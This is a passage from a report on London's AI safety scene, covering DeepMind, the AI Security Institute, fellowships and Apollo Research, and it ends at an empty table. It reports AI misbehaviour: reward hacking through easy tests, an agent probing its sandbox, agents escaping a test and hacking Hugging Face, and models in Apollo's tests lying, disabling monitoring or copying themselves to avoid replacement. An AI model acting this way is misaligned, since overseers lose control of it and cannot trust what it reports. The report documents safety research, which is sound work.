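The new offices have room for over 900 more people than OpenAI and Anthropic employed in London in April 2026. If Anthropic filled its building and kept the same proportion of safety researchers, it would have about 240 there, several times the size of DeepMind's team in 2024. Neither company has promised to keep any particular proportion.

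### Conjecture, a company founded for safety

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It raised venture capital, which was unusual in a field funded mostly by grants. *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup* lists Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried among Conjecture's investors. Venture money let Conjecture start without persuading Open Philanthropy to fund it, but investors normally expect a company to make money eventually.

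Conjecture's main project, Cognitive Emulation, is an attempt to build AI that reaches human-level ability by reasoning in ways people can follow and control. In an ordinary large model, most of the computation happens in numbers that nobody can read directly, and researchers try to make the model safe afterward. Conjecture wants to make the system understandable by design. However, such a system has to compete with models from much richer companies that accept no such restriction. If it were much less capable, few customers would choose it, and the dangerous models would still exist.

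Conjecture remains small. A mid-2026 job listing, Rocketlist's *Conjecture*, shows 18 employees, six open roles and $25 million raised. The staff figure is only a rough guide because job boards can be out of date. By then, Anthropic's London office, which opened a year after Conjecture, had more than ten times as many people.

Conjecture is also weak evidence that London's big laboratories produce founders. Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online and built open language models. They hired in London, but the team had formed elsewhere. The people DeepMind's researchers advised seem to have joined existing employers more often than they started new organizations.

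### Where the decisions are made

London's strongest claim to influence is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there. Members of Shah's team generally choose their own projects, provided they can persuade Shah that the work could make AI safer and can find enough collaborators. Shah guessed that his own views accounted for about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number made up. The team also led the writing of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it plans to respond to them. The team is fairly small and mostly in London, but the framework covers all of Google.

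When an 80,000 Hours listener asked whether the safety team could veto a model's launch, Shah said its role was advisory. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who began as DeepMind's head of safety and now co-leads post-training for Gemini, Google's main AI model. Post-training shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. If Dragan agrees with Shah, she recommends against the launch, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive in California, can overrule them.

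Dragan is also an associate professor at UC Berkeley, so the London safety team usually reaches Google's top management through someone with a post in the city where the field's researchers first gathered. Her professorship shows that a company's headquarters can be a poor guide to where its senior safety people are, though it doesn't prove that any particular decision was made in Berkeley.

Shah disagrees that his team needs a veto. He thinks its job is to give decision-makers the right information, and that treating the company as an opponent would be unhealthy. He also gives a practical reason why good safety ideas go unused. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed and skill in many languages, and a change meant to improve safety can damage something unrelated, so Google can make only a few safety changes at a time. If Shah is right, safety researchers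 gain a lot from working closely with the people who build Gemini. The team has moved toward that kind of work since 2024, which may be one reason it is growing in California.

Distance from the Bay Area also affects whether other researchers hear about the team's work. Shah said that ideas in AI safety often spread by word of mouth and that his team was "a little bit less plugged into" those conversations. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought too little attention had gone to one paper on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training by cheating.

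A model that has to write tests for a program and then write the program could learn to write easy tests that a bad program will pass. Ordinary training encourages this, because the reward for passing also strengthens the earlier choice to write easy tests. DeepMind's MONA method rewards the two steps separately. A judge rates the tests on how useful they look, and later results don't change the rating. The model then gains nothing by writing easy tests, even if the judge couldn't have spotted the trick. The drawback is that the model also can't learn a good strategy that the judge fails to appreciate.

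Ideas seem to have traveled more easily in the other direction. When asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named the work on AI control by Redwood Research in Berkeley. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. This is one person's impression, and good papers can be overlooked anywhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so their London researchers are further from company leadership than DeepMind's are. Chen's promise to OpenAI's London staff was about research and did not specify who would decide whether a model was safe to release. In its advertisement for a *Technical Threat Investigator*, a remote post based in Britain, OpenAI asks for regular in-person contact with San Francisco and offers help to anyone who would rather move there.

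## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a part of the British government that employs safety researchers in London. It tests new AI models, often before their public release, and advises ministers on the risks. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, which is very roughly the number of safety researchers at the London offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

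### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. Ministers modeled it on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, which had brought in outsiders and bought vaccines faster than an ordinary department could have. They chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce was also supposed to strengthen Britain's own AI industry, but under Hogarth it concentrated on safety.

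Sunak then hosted the first international summit on AI safety on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center of the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release, though no law required the companies to keep this political promise. To do Britain's share of the testing, Sunak turned the taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute. Henry de Zoete, his adviser on AI, led the British work on the summit and the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

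In May 2024, during the institute's first year, the government announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco that summer. The government wanted to recruit researchers who lived in the Bay Area, where the field had first gathered, and to work more closely with the labs there. The institute was the largest public investment in AI safety outside the United States, and its London headquarters had a little over 30 technical staff at the time.

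The institute took its present name in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Three days earlier in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had complained about excessive worry over AI safety, and some critics took the new name as a concession to Washington. The change narrowed the institute's work, but its research into loss of control grew over the following year.

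### Hiring inside the civil service

Like FHI at Oxford, AISI struggled to hire quickly under rules made for a different kind of employer. British law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs, which can take months. Leading AI researchers are used to starting work about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

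The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions. In 2024 AISI's parent department argued that it needed one because the work was urgent and nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The commission responded with what it calls class approvals, each of which covers a group of appointments if the jobs are of an agreed type and the candidates pass technical and behavioral interviews. The department reports its appointments to the commission, which publishes the names of the more senior appointees. The commission approved a few posts at first, allowed more once it trusted AISI's reporting, and later offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

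These appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), for example, lists a head of testing on a 24-month term. FHI's contracts were about as short, but AISI had the prime minister's support, and its regulator looked for ways to let it hire quickly.

AISI pays well by civil service standards but poorly compared with the AI industry. It adds an allowance to the normal salary of technical staff, and its advertisements have offered the most experienced researchers up to about £145,000. *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 advertisement for its top administrative job, listed a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. The post was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and some Europeans and Turks already settled there. These rules exclude most Americans, which is a serious limit because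 so many senior people in the field are American.

The institute can offer other things researchers want. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its staff can study models that university researchers cannot yet use. They can also publish unwelcome results about a company's model without working for that company. In its early years, AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, as chief technology officer.

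By June 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, including 100 or more in technical jobs. Some people leave, as Tom Davidson did for Forethought, and short appointments make this more likely. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy as it grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff", became chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026, according to the charity's announcement, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. The institute loses experience when people leave, but other safety organizations gain staff who know how a government works.

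AISI's budget is £66 million a year, roughly seven times what GovAI spent in 2025. *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in A.I.* (Satariano, New York Times, May 24, 2026) gives a much larger figure, £360 million. That is almost certainly a total for several years, since it equals nearly five and a half years of the annual budget. In November 2026 the government added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives no separate figure for AISI, so the institute's share could be small.

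### Testing a model

Much of the testing consists of trying to make a model misbehave. Satariano described four of the institute's experts, in a building on Parliament Square, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they attacked it with an algorithm they had built for the purpose. Tests like this measure a company's safeguards, while others measure what a model can do if it has no safeguards or someone gets around them.

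AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was of the second kind. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding security flaws that it gave access only to selected organizations. AISI's researchers used it under their voluntary arrangement with the company and set it two types of task.

In the first type of test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Finding the text proves that the break-in worked, so scoring is simple. But each task tests only one or two skills, and a real attacker needs to use many skills in the right order. So for the second type, the institute builds a simulated company network and asks the model to take it over. The main simulation has 32 steps, from looking around the network to gaining full control of it.

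The AI Security Institute reported "continued improvement" on the first type and "significant improvement" on the second. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Long attacks can suddenly become possible while progress on single tasks looks steady, partly because small gains at each step compound. A model that gets one try at each step and succeeds 90 percent of the time has about a 3 percent chance of completing all 32 steps. At 95 percent, the chance rises to about 19 percent. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever a task needs many successes in a row.

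The simulated network had weak defenses and no staff watching for intruders. The test therefore showed that the model could take over a small, poorly protected network by itself, but not how it would do against a well-defended bank. A defended network would be a fairer test of the danger to large companies, but it would be much harder to build and keep consistent across models.

The institute has also measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on cyber tasks. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which makes its safeguards easy to remove. The institute found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that learns in April that a closed model can take over a small network may therefore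 have until the autumn or so to improve its defenses before criminals can download a similar model. This makes early access valuable, and a delay of even a few weeks matters more now that the gap is shorter.

AISI gives its results to the company and to the government, and publishes some of them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests and found that AI had outperformed human experts on some tasks in biology, chemistry and computer security. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's tests had also uncovered many weaknesses in companies' models (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). It is harder to judge how much safer the testing made the models. AISI and the companies know which flaws the companies fixed, but they have reasons to keep the details secret, and both benefit if the arrangement looks successful.

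### Inspect

In May 2024, AISI also released Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, for other testers to use for free. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. Before then, many research groups wrote their own code for each test, and small differences in how they worded questions or counted correct answers made their results hard to compare.

An evaluation in Inspect begins with a dataset, which lists tasks and the correct result for each. A "solver" then controls how the model works on the task. It may send the model a single question, or let the model run commands on a computer, see the results and try again until it finishes or runs out of time. A "scorer" compares the outcome with the correct result. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the dataset holds the instructions and the hidden text, the solver gives the model a command line, and the scorer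 checks whether the model found the text. A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model name in the settings. Inspect also keeps a full record of each run, so people can check whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test was broken.

Letting a model run commands is risky, so testers normally put it in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be isolated from other systems. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox on its research platform, even though staff had taken some precautions to hide where the agent was. The agent also worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such leaks can make a test of behavior unreliable, because a model that can tell it is in a laboratory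 may behave better there than elsewhere.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent testers now use Inspect, including some in the United States. It suggests that Inspect could become the standard for companies and public bodies, which would give British firms an advantage because they know it best. Inspect may be AISI's most secure source of influence, since neither a company nor a foreign government can take it away, but it only helps people test models they already have access to.

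### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside research. In October 2024 it opened its first grant program, for work on protecting society from the risks of AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which had more than £15 million for alignment research. The project's partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the American charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later.

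By June 2026 the project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, an average of about £450,000 each. It looks for applicants from fields such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, many of whom have never worked on AI safety. With a grant, a tenured mathematician can work on AI safety without moving to London or Berkeley or joining an AI company.

The Alignment Project also moves some grant decisions away from the Bay Area. A research group that Coefficient Giving turned down used to have few other places to seek several hundred thousand pounds. It can now apply to a British public body with its own reviewers. The project is only partly independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for research that might show their methods to be inadequate. Public money and outside applicants reduce this conflict of interest, though a government program with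 no commercial partners would reduce it further.

### What happens when a company says no

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, and companies were slow to give it access even after the Bletchley summit. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major lab that had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed it later that year, and testing became routine enough that AISI's staff came to rely on it.

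In September 2026 the White House interrupted the arrangement. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, does most of that testing. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American computer systems before partners received the models. The official added, "Because they're American companies", a remark repeated in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

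The official's reason makes some sense for models that can find unknown security flaws. Whoever gets such a model first can find the flaws first, and even an ally might keep a few secret for its own spies to use. But the delay also hurt Americans, because the companies lost an early warning about their own products from AISI, which had more experience with these tests than almost any other government body.

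Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI might not get access to these models, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The company had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organizations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access to other countries. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

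The White House had withdrawn the request by October 11, when the Telegraph reported the reversal. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening toward international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had held back Mythos 5.1 before the request became public.

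The interruption could happen again. Parliament could require companies to share models with AISI as a condition of selling them in Britain, and Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI, but by November 2026 the government had not given AISI such a power. A law might not have helped much in September. If the White House told a company to withhold a model and Britain ordered the company to share it, the company would probably obey the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff, and release the model late in Britain or not at all. The same is probably true of Google DeepMind, whose researchers AISI can easily meet in London, because Google is an American company.

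### New leaders and a warning

AISI was changing its leaders at the same time. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had left in 2025 to oversee AI policy in the parent department, and Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. In June 2026 the institute advertised for two leaders of equal rank, a director to oversee policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer to oversee science.

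De Zoete, who had helped set up the institute under Sunak, became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had advised the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford for part of the time since Sunak's defeat. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who had been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, became chief strategy officer. Beaumont returned to GCHQ.

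Then Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI, citing personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University in California, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government announced the changes on September 23, the day before Politico's report on the White House request and in the same week that AISI lost access to important models.

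The changes may have given the institute more influence in government, because people who built AISI now work close to the prime minister. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, abolished the technology department that AISI belonged to and set up an AI Taskforce in his own office. Ilott leads it, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported, and Leung advises it on security.

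In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned on November 29 about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. They saw evidence that this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

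Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and published the four-page letter that afternoon. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed to the institute the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows Burnham making that remark himself after finishing the quotation. De Zoete and Burnikell were more careful in the passages he read, so a reader who knows only the news report would overestimate how sure they were.

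Even so, a prime minister had made a public commitment based on his own researchers' advice. Burnham proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the labs, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. This gives the institute a role in writing rules as well as testing models, though the United States and China still need to agree to the rules.

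### The argument over its purpose

Beaumont's appointment in 2025 revived the worry that AISI was turning into a security agency. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called it a step toward defense "and away from safety". Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted a firmer focus on national security and closer ties to the intelligence agencies.

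This was a reasonable prediction, but AISI's later work only partly supports it. During Beaumont's year in charge, the institute awarded the Alignment Project's first grants and continued to study whether AI systems could escape human control. Most of the letter to Burnham that became public concerned loss of control, which was the founders' main fear in 2023. Security officials and safety researchers want many of the same tests, because a model that can take over a network is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts by itself. People whose main concern is discrimination by AI systems have a stronger complaint, because the government explicitly took that work away from AISI.

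A harder dispute is whether testing without legal powers is enough. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident that July in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA was one of the first backers of the Alignment Project, so her concern about conflicts of interest is also relevant to AISI.

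Supporters of the voluntary arrangement can point out that companies show AISI more than any law has so far required of them, and that they might share only the minimum if AISI became a regulator. Its researchers learn about safeguards and training methods in conversations that lawyers would attend if it were one. The September dispute weakens this argument but does not settle it. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models at the request of a foreign government, even though their relations with AISI remained friendly.

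Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that early access may stop again and want AISI to depend on it less. They suggest that AISI help British firms become trusted testers, set requirements for testing AI used in vital services such as power and water, and take on neglected research such as verification of AI agreements, where other countries might trust a British institute more than an American or Chinese one. They also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder.

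AISI already funds research, however, and has good reason to keep the Alignment Project. Administering grants takes staff time, but the project has brought more than 60 teams into work that 100 employees could not cover alone. Helping firms sell testing services would also take staff time and bring the institute closer to promoting an industry than to checking one. Verification research looks like a better use of its staff, because it draws on skills they already have and few private companies will pay for it.

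### Policy groups around Westminster

Private groups in London also try to influence what the government does with AISI's findings. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that advises British officials on extreme risks, published *Future Proof*, and Jess Whittlestone, one of the report's Cambridge authors, later joined the think tank to lead its work on AI. It has called for a system for reporting AI incidents to the government, much as near misses are reported to air accident investigators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, has argued that AISI needs legal powers and that laboratory tests can miss harms that appear only when people use a model.

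ControlAI, a safety organization in London, campaigns publicly for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can show how to control it. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, previously worked on policy at Conjecture. Its staff brief members of Parliament individually and ask them to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had given their support by December 2025.

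Companies that test AI have also grown up nearby. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research, which checks whether models deceive their users, and Faculty, which does AI work for companies and government. They credit AISI and the Bletchley summit with an industry of 12,500 jobs that adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. That count covers every kind of AI assurance, including checks on ordinary business software for errors or bias, and some of the firms are older than the institute. Probably only a few hundred of those jobs involve the risks that AISI was set up to study.

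## Shared offices and training fellowships in London

AISI and nearby organizations mostly want people who can already run experiments or write policy papers, and university courses seldom teach people to do either for AI safety. A handful of London nonprofits try to teach these skills. Several have worked from the same office near Old Street, run for safety researchers by a charity called the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). With luck, a newcomer can get from a first course to a research job in a year or two, though many people skip steps and the later programs reject most applicants.

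### From a first course to a paid project

BlueDot Impact teaches the introductory courses. Participants study online and part-time. They read about how advanced AI could cause serious harm and what researchers and governments might do about it, then discuss the material in small groups. They earn nothing, but they can keep their jobs while they find out whether the field suits them. By about 2024 the community around BlueDot's main courses had 1,500 people, according to *Community Manager*, a BlueDot job advertisement. Participants needn't live in London, but BlueDot has had desks at LISA and has helped run LISA's hackathons, where beginners can meet people who work in the field full-time.

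The next step is a technical one, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a machine learning boot camp that lasts four to five weeks. Participants build and train small models, study how language models work internally, and write evaluations. James Fox, who helped found LISA, and his colleagues wrote that ARENA should give people the skills, community and confidence to contribute to technical safety work. ARENA has usually covered travel and housing but has not paid a wage, so anyone with a job has to take a month off or quit.

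LASR Labs puts participants in small teams that each spend about three months writing a paper with an experienced supervisor. Pivotal Research pairs each fellow with a mentor for about two months, and some of its projects are in governance. Both programs pay a stipend. GovAI's three-month fellowship is for people who want to work on governance. Fellows choose their own project, write it up under supervision, and attend seminars meant to give them a broad view of the field.

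The best known of these programs is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. In the round that starts in January 2027, fellows earn $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS also pays for their housing, travel and weekday meals. MATS told applicants that a fellow on a technical project can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and usually has a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps with planning and tries to notice early when a project is stuck.

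Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and about 80 percent of applicants succeed. By the end of the extension, they typically have at least one paper at a major machine learning conference and their next job or grant, according to MATS's job advertisement *Program Manager* (2026).

The order of the steps matters. In a 2024 MATS survey, one alumnus who took ARENA after the fellowship said they would rather have done MATS a year later, with the skills ARENA had taught. But ARENA is the step that people with rent to pay and no savings can least afford. In the same survey, 30 percent of respondents said they would have done MATS without a stipend, but they had all managed to attend, so the figure doesn't cover people who could not afford the earlier steps.

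### How MATS divides its program

MATS planned its largest round for the summer of 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Most of the fellows were to work in Berkeley. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for applicants, said that some fellows might work in London because a few mentors lived in Britain, and that anyone who couldn't get an American visa could work there instead. MATS kept both the Berkeley and London offices for a round from September 28 to December 4, 2026, and for the one that begins in January.

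The split therefore depends largely on where mentors are based. The Alignment Research Center, for example, wanted its fellows in its Berkeley office, though it said it might take someone in London. London could grow quickly as a MATS site if more senior researchers there agreed to mentor.

MATS arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for the United States but offers no visa support for London. London therefore works best as a fallback for people who already have the right to be in Britain, and less well for someone like an Indian engineer who has been refused an American visa.

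London has a larger role in the extension than in the main program. The extension has had 70 to 80 fellows at a time, some in London, some in Berkeley and some working remotely, but MATS doesn't say how many are in each group. Someone who spends 12 weeks in Berkeley and then a year in London has spent about four-fifths of the fellowship in London, so counting only the main program understates the city's role. MATS now has its own office on Central Street and a London director. The London branch is still catching up with Berkeley, though, and in the spring MATS advertised for its first community manager in the city (*Community Manager (London)*, 2026).

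### LISA

LISA grew out of MATS and opened in September 2023, six months after Lightcone closed its office in Berkeley. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who run MATS, were among LISA's founders, and Mike Brozowski, its first operations director, had managed MATS's business operations in London. Smith had also worked for Lightcone.

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing London. It was the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. Many capable researchers in Europe wanted to work on safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners or family. The government had just founded its safety institute, and officials and researchers were within half an hour of each other. Hardly anyone had spent money on a place for these people to meet. The founders were raising funds when they wrote this, but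 the first reason has become stronger since then because OpenAI and Anthropic have taken much larger buildings.

They also wanted to help the many strong researchers who finished MATS or a PhD and then couldn't find a job, because the field had so few. Working alone on short grants, these researchers had nobody to check their ideas and spent time setting up companies or bank accounts. LISA offered them desks, meals, meeting rooms, and help with immigration and administration.

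In an early funding request, LISA estimated that its staff and a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per person. Lightcone's office had cost about $13,000 per person a year before counting its own staff, so London would have been cheaper if the desks were full. Subsidized desks and ten research fellowships of about $100,000 each would have raised LISA's total to $3.74 million.

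Open Philanthropy and a smaller program, Lightspeed Grants, paid for the first six months. Open Philanthropy gave £640,000 over two years for the shared office and added £563,600 for general costs in July 2024. In March 2025 it gave a further £1,268,000, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). These three grants total nearly £2.5 million, and Open Philanthropy also made a separate grant of $237,000. The March 2025 grant would have paid for about 16 months of the basic office at the cost originally estimated.

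By early 2025 LISA had five full-time staff. Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact were resident organizations, and ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal and the MATS extension all used the office. Individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other organizations and universities also worked there. An operations director and a research director had been running LISA, which was then looking for its first chief executive. These figures are nearly two years old, and the mix of people at LISA has probably changed since MATS now has its own office.

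It is hard to tell how much research the office caused. LISA's funding request listed five papers whose authors mainly worked there, including a well-known one on the "reversal curse", which found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. Another used a method called sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. But all five papers came out in September or October 2023, when LISA had been open for a few weeks at most, so the authors must have done most of the work before it opened.

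The evidence on hiring is a little better. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight of MATS wrote that many fellows in one round had found collaborators at LISA and that one had taken a job with a tenant. That is only one hire, and Sleight was helping LISA make its case to outsiders. Still, LISA may have an advantage over Lightcone's office, where Ben Pace saw few new collaborations. New groups of trainees keep arriving at LISA, and most of them don't yet know their potential collaborators.

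### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is the best example of an organization that developed in this setting. It began in May 2023, and MATS lists it among the companies its alumni co-founded. One alumnus said in the 2024 survey that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo was among LISA's first tenants, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, sat on the board that helped LISA choose new members. By mid-2025 Apollo had its own office in the same building, according to its job advertisement *Finance Manager*.

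Apollo studies scheming, which means an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't want. For the Bletchley summit, its researchers had a language model manage a simulated stock portfolio, pressured it to make money, and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Apollo Research (2024) reported that the BBC and Bloomberg covered the experiment, when the group was less than a year old.

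In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published what Apollo Research's *About Apollo* calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme "in context", meaning in response to information they come across during a task. The researchers gave each model a goal and put files in its working environment showing that its developers meant to replace it or wanted something else. Some models tried to switch off the monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere, and some lied about it afterward. In many of the tests, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, so the results are better evidence that models could scheme than that they would do so unprompted.

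Apollo has since moved beyond testing and now prioritizes a "science of scheming", the study of whether longer and harder training pushes models toward deception. It made this change because tests have become less reliable as models reason more about whether someone is watching them, and because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will be like.

In January 2026 Apollo left the nonprofit that had handled its money and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing too fast to meet as a nonprofit. The company raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, and it sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents as they write code. Donors still pay for part of its governance work and research.

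The change gives Apollo a source of money that few safety organizations in London have, but it creates a conflict of interest. The companies whose models Apollo tests are among the most likely buyers of its services. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, holds that seat. He can object publicly or resign, but the other two directors can outvote him.

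### Who gets in

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and took 81 fellows. The director's introduction to GovAI's report gives 74, perhaps because he counted only full-time participants. One London group started in January and another in July, and GovAI's first Washington group started in October. GovAI doesn't break down the 81 by city. For 2026 it planned to take about 100 fellows in total, with a larger Washington group in the summer at the same time as one in London.

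MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round, made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

These figures suggest that GovAI took about 1 in 220 applicants and MATS about 1 in 18, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. GovAI's total covers three groups over a year, so someone who applied to all three may be counted three times. MATS counted each person once, for a single round, and it counted offers, some of which people may have declined. Governance programs also require less specialized training, so more people can apply.

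Repeat applications can't explain the whole gap. If every GovAI applicant had applied three times, there would still have been 6,000 people for 81 places, or 1 in 74. GovAI probably does have many more applicants per place, but that doesn't mean its fellows are better, because the ratio also depends on how many applications are hopeless.

MATS has published an unusually frank analysis of how it selects applicants. It used a language model to screen the initial applications and grade the next stage. Applicants may not use one to write their applications unless a task allows it. About 600 people reached the last stage, where mentors ranked them.

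In earlier rounds MATS had used a standard coding test. In a random pairing of an admitted and a rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score about 70 to 78 percent of the time. Yet among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated their work. This is partly a statistical effect, since MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, most of whom had scored well. But application data as a whole explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive rounds. Some of the people MATS rejected would probably have done as well as some it accepted.

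### Where alumni go

MATS has surveyed its alumni at least twice, and both MATS and GovAI publish a figure for how many stay in the field. MATS warns that its 2025 survey drew a disproportionate share of responses from alumni who were successful and still involved in AI safety.

| Evidence | People covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
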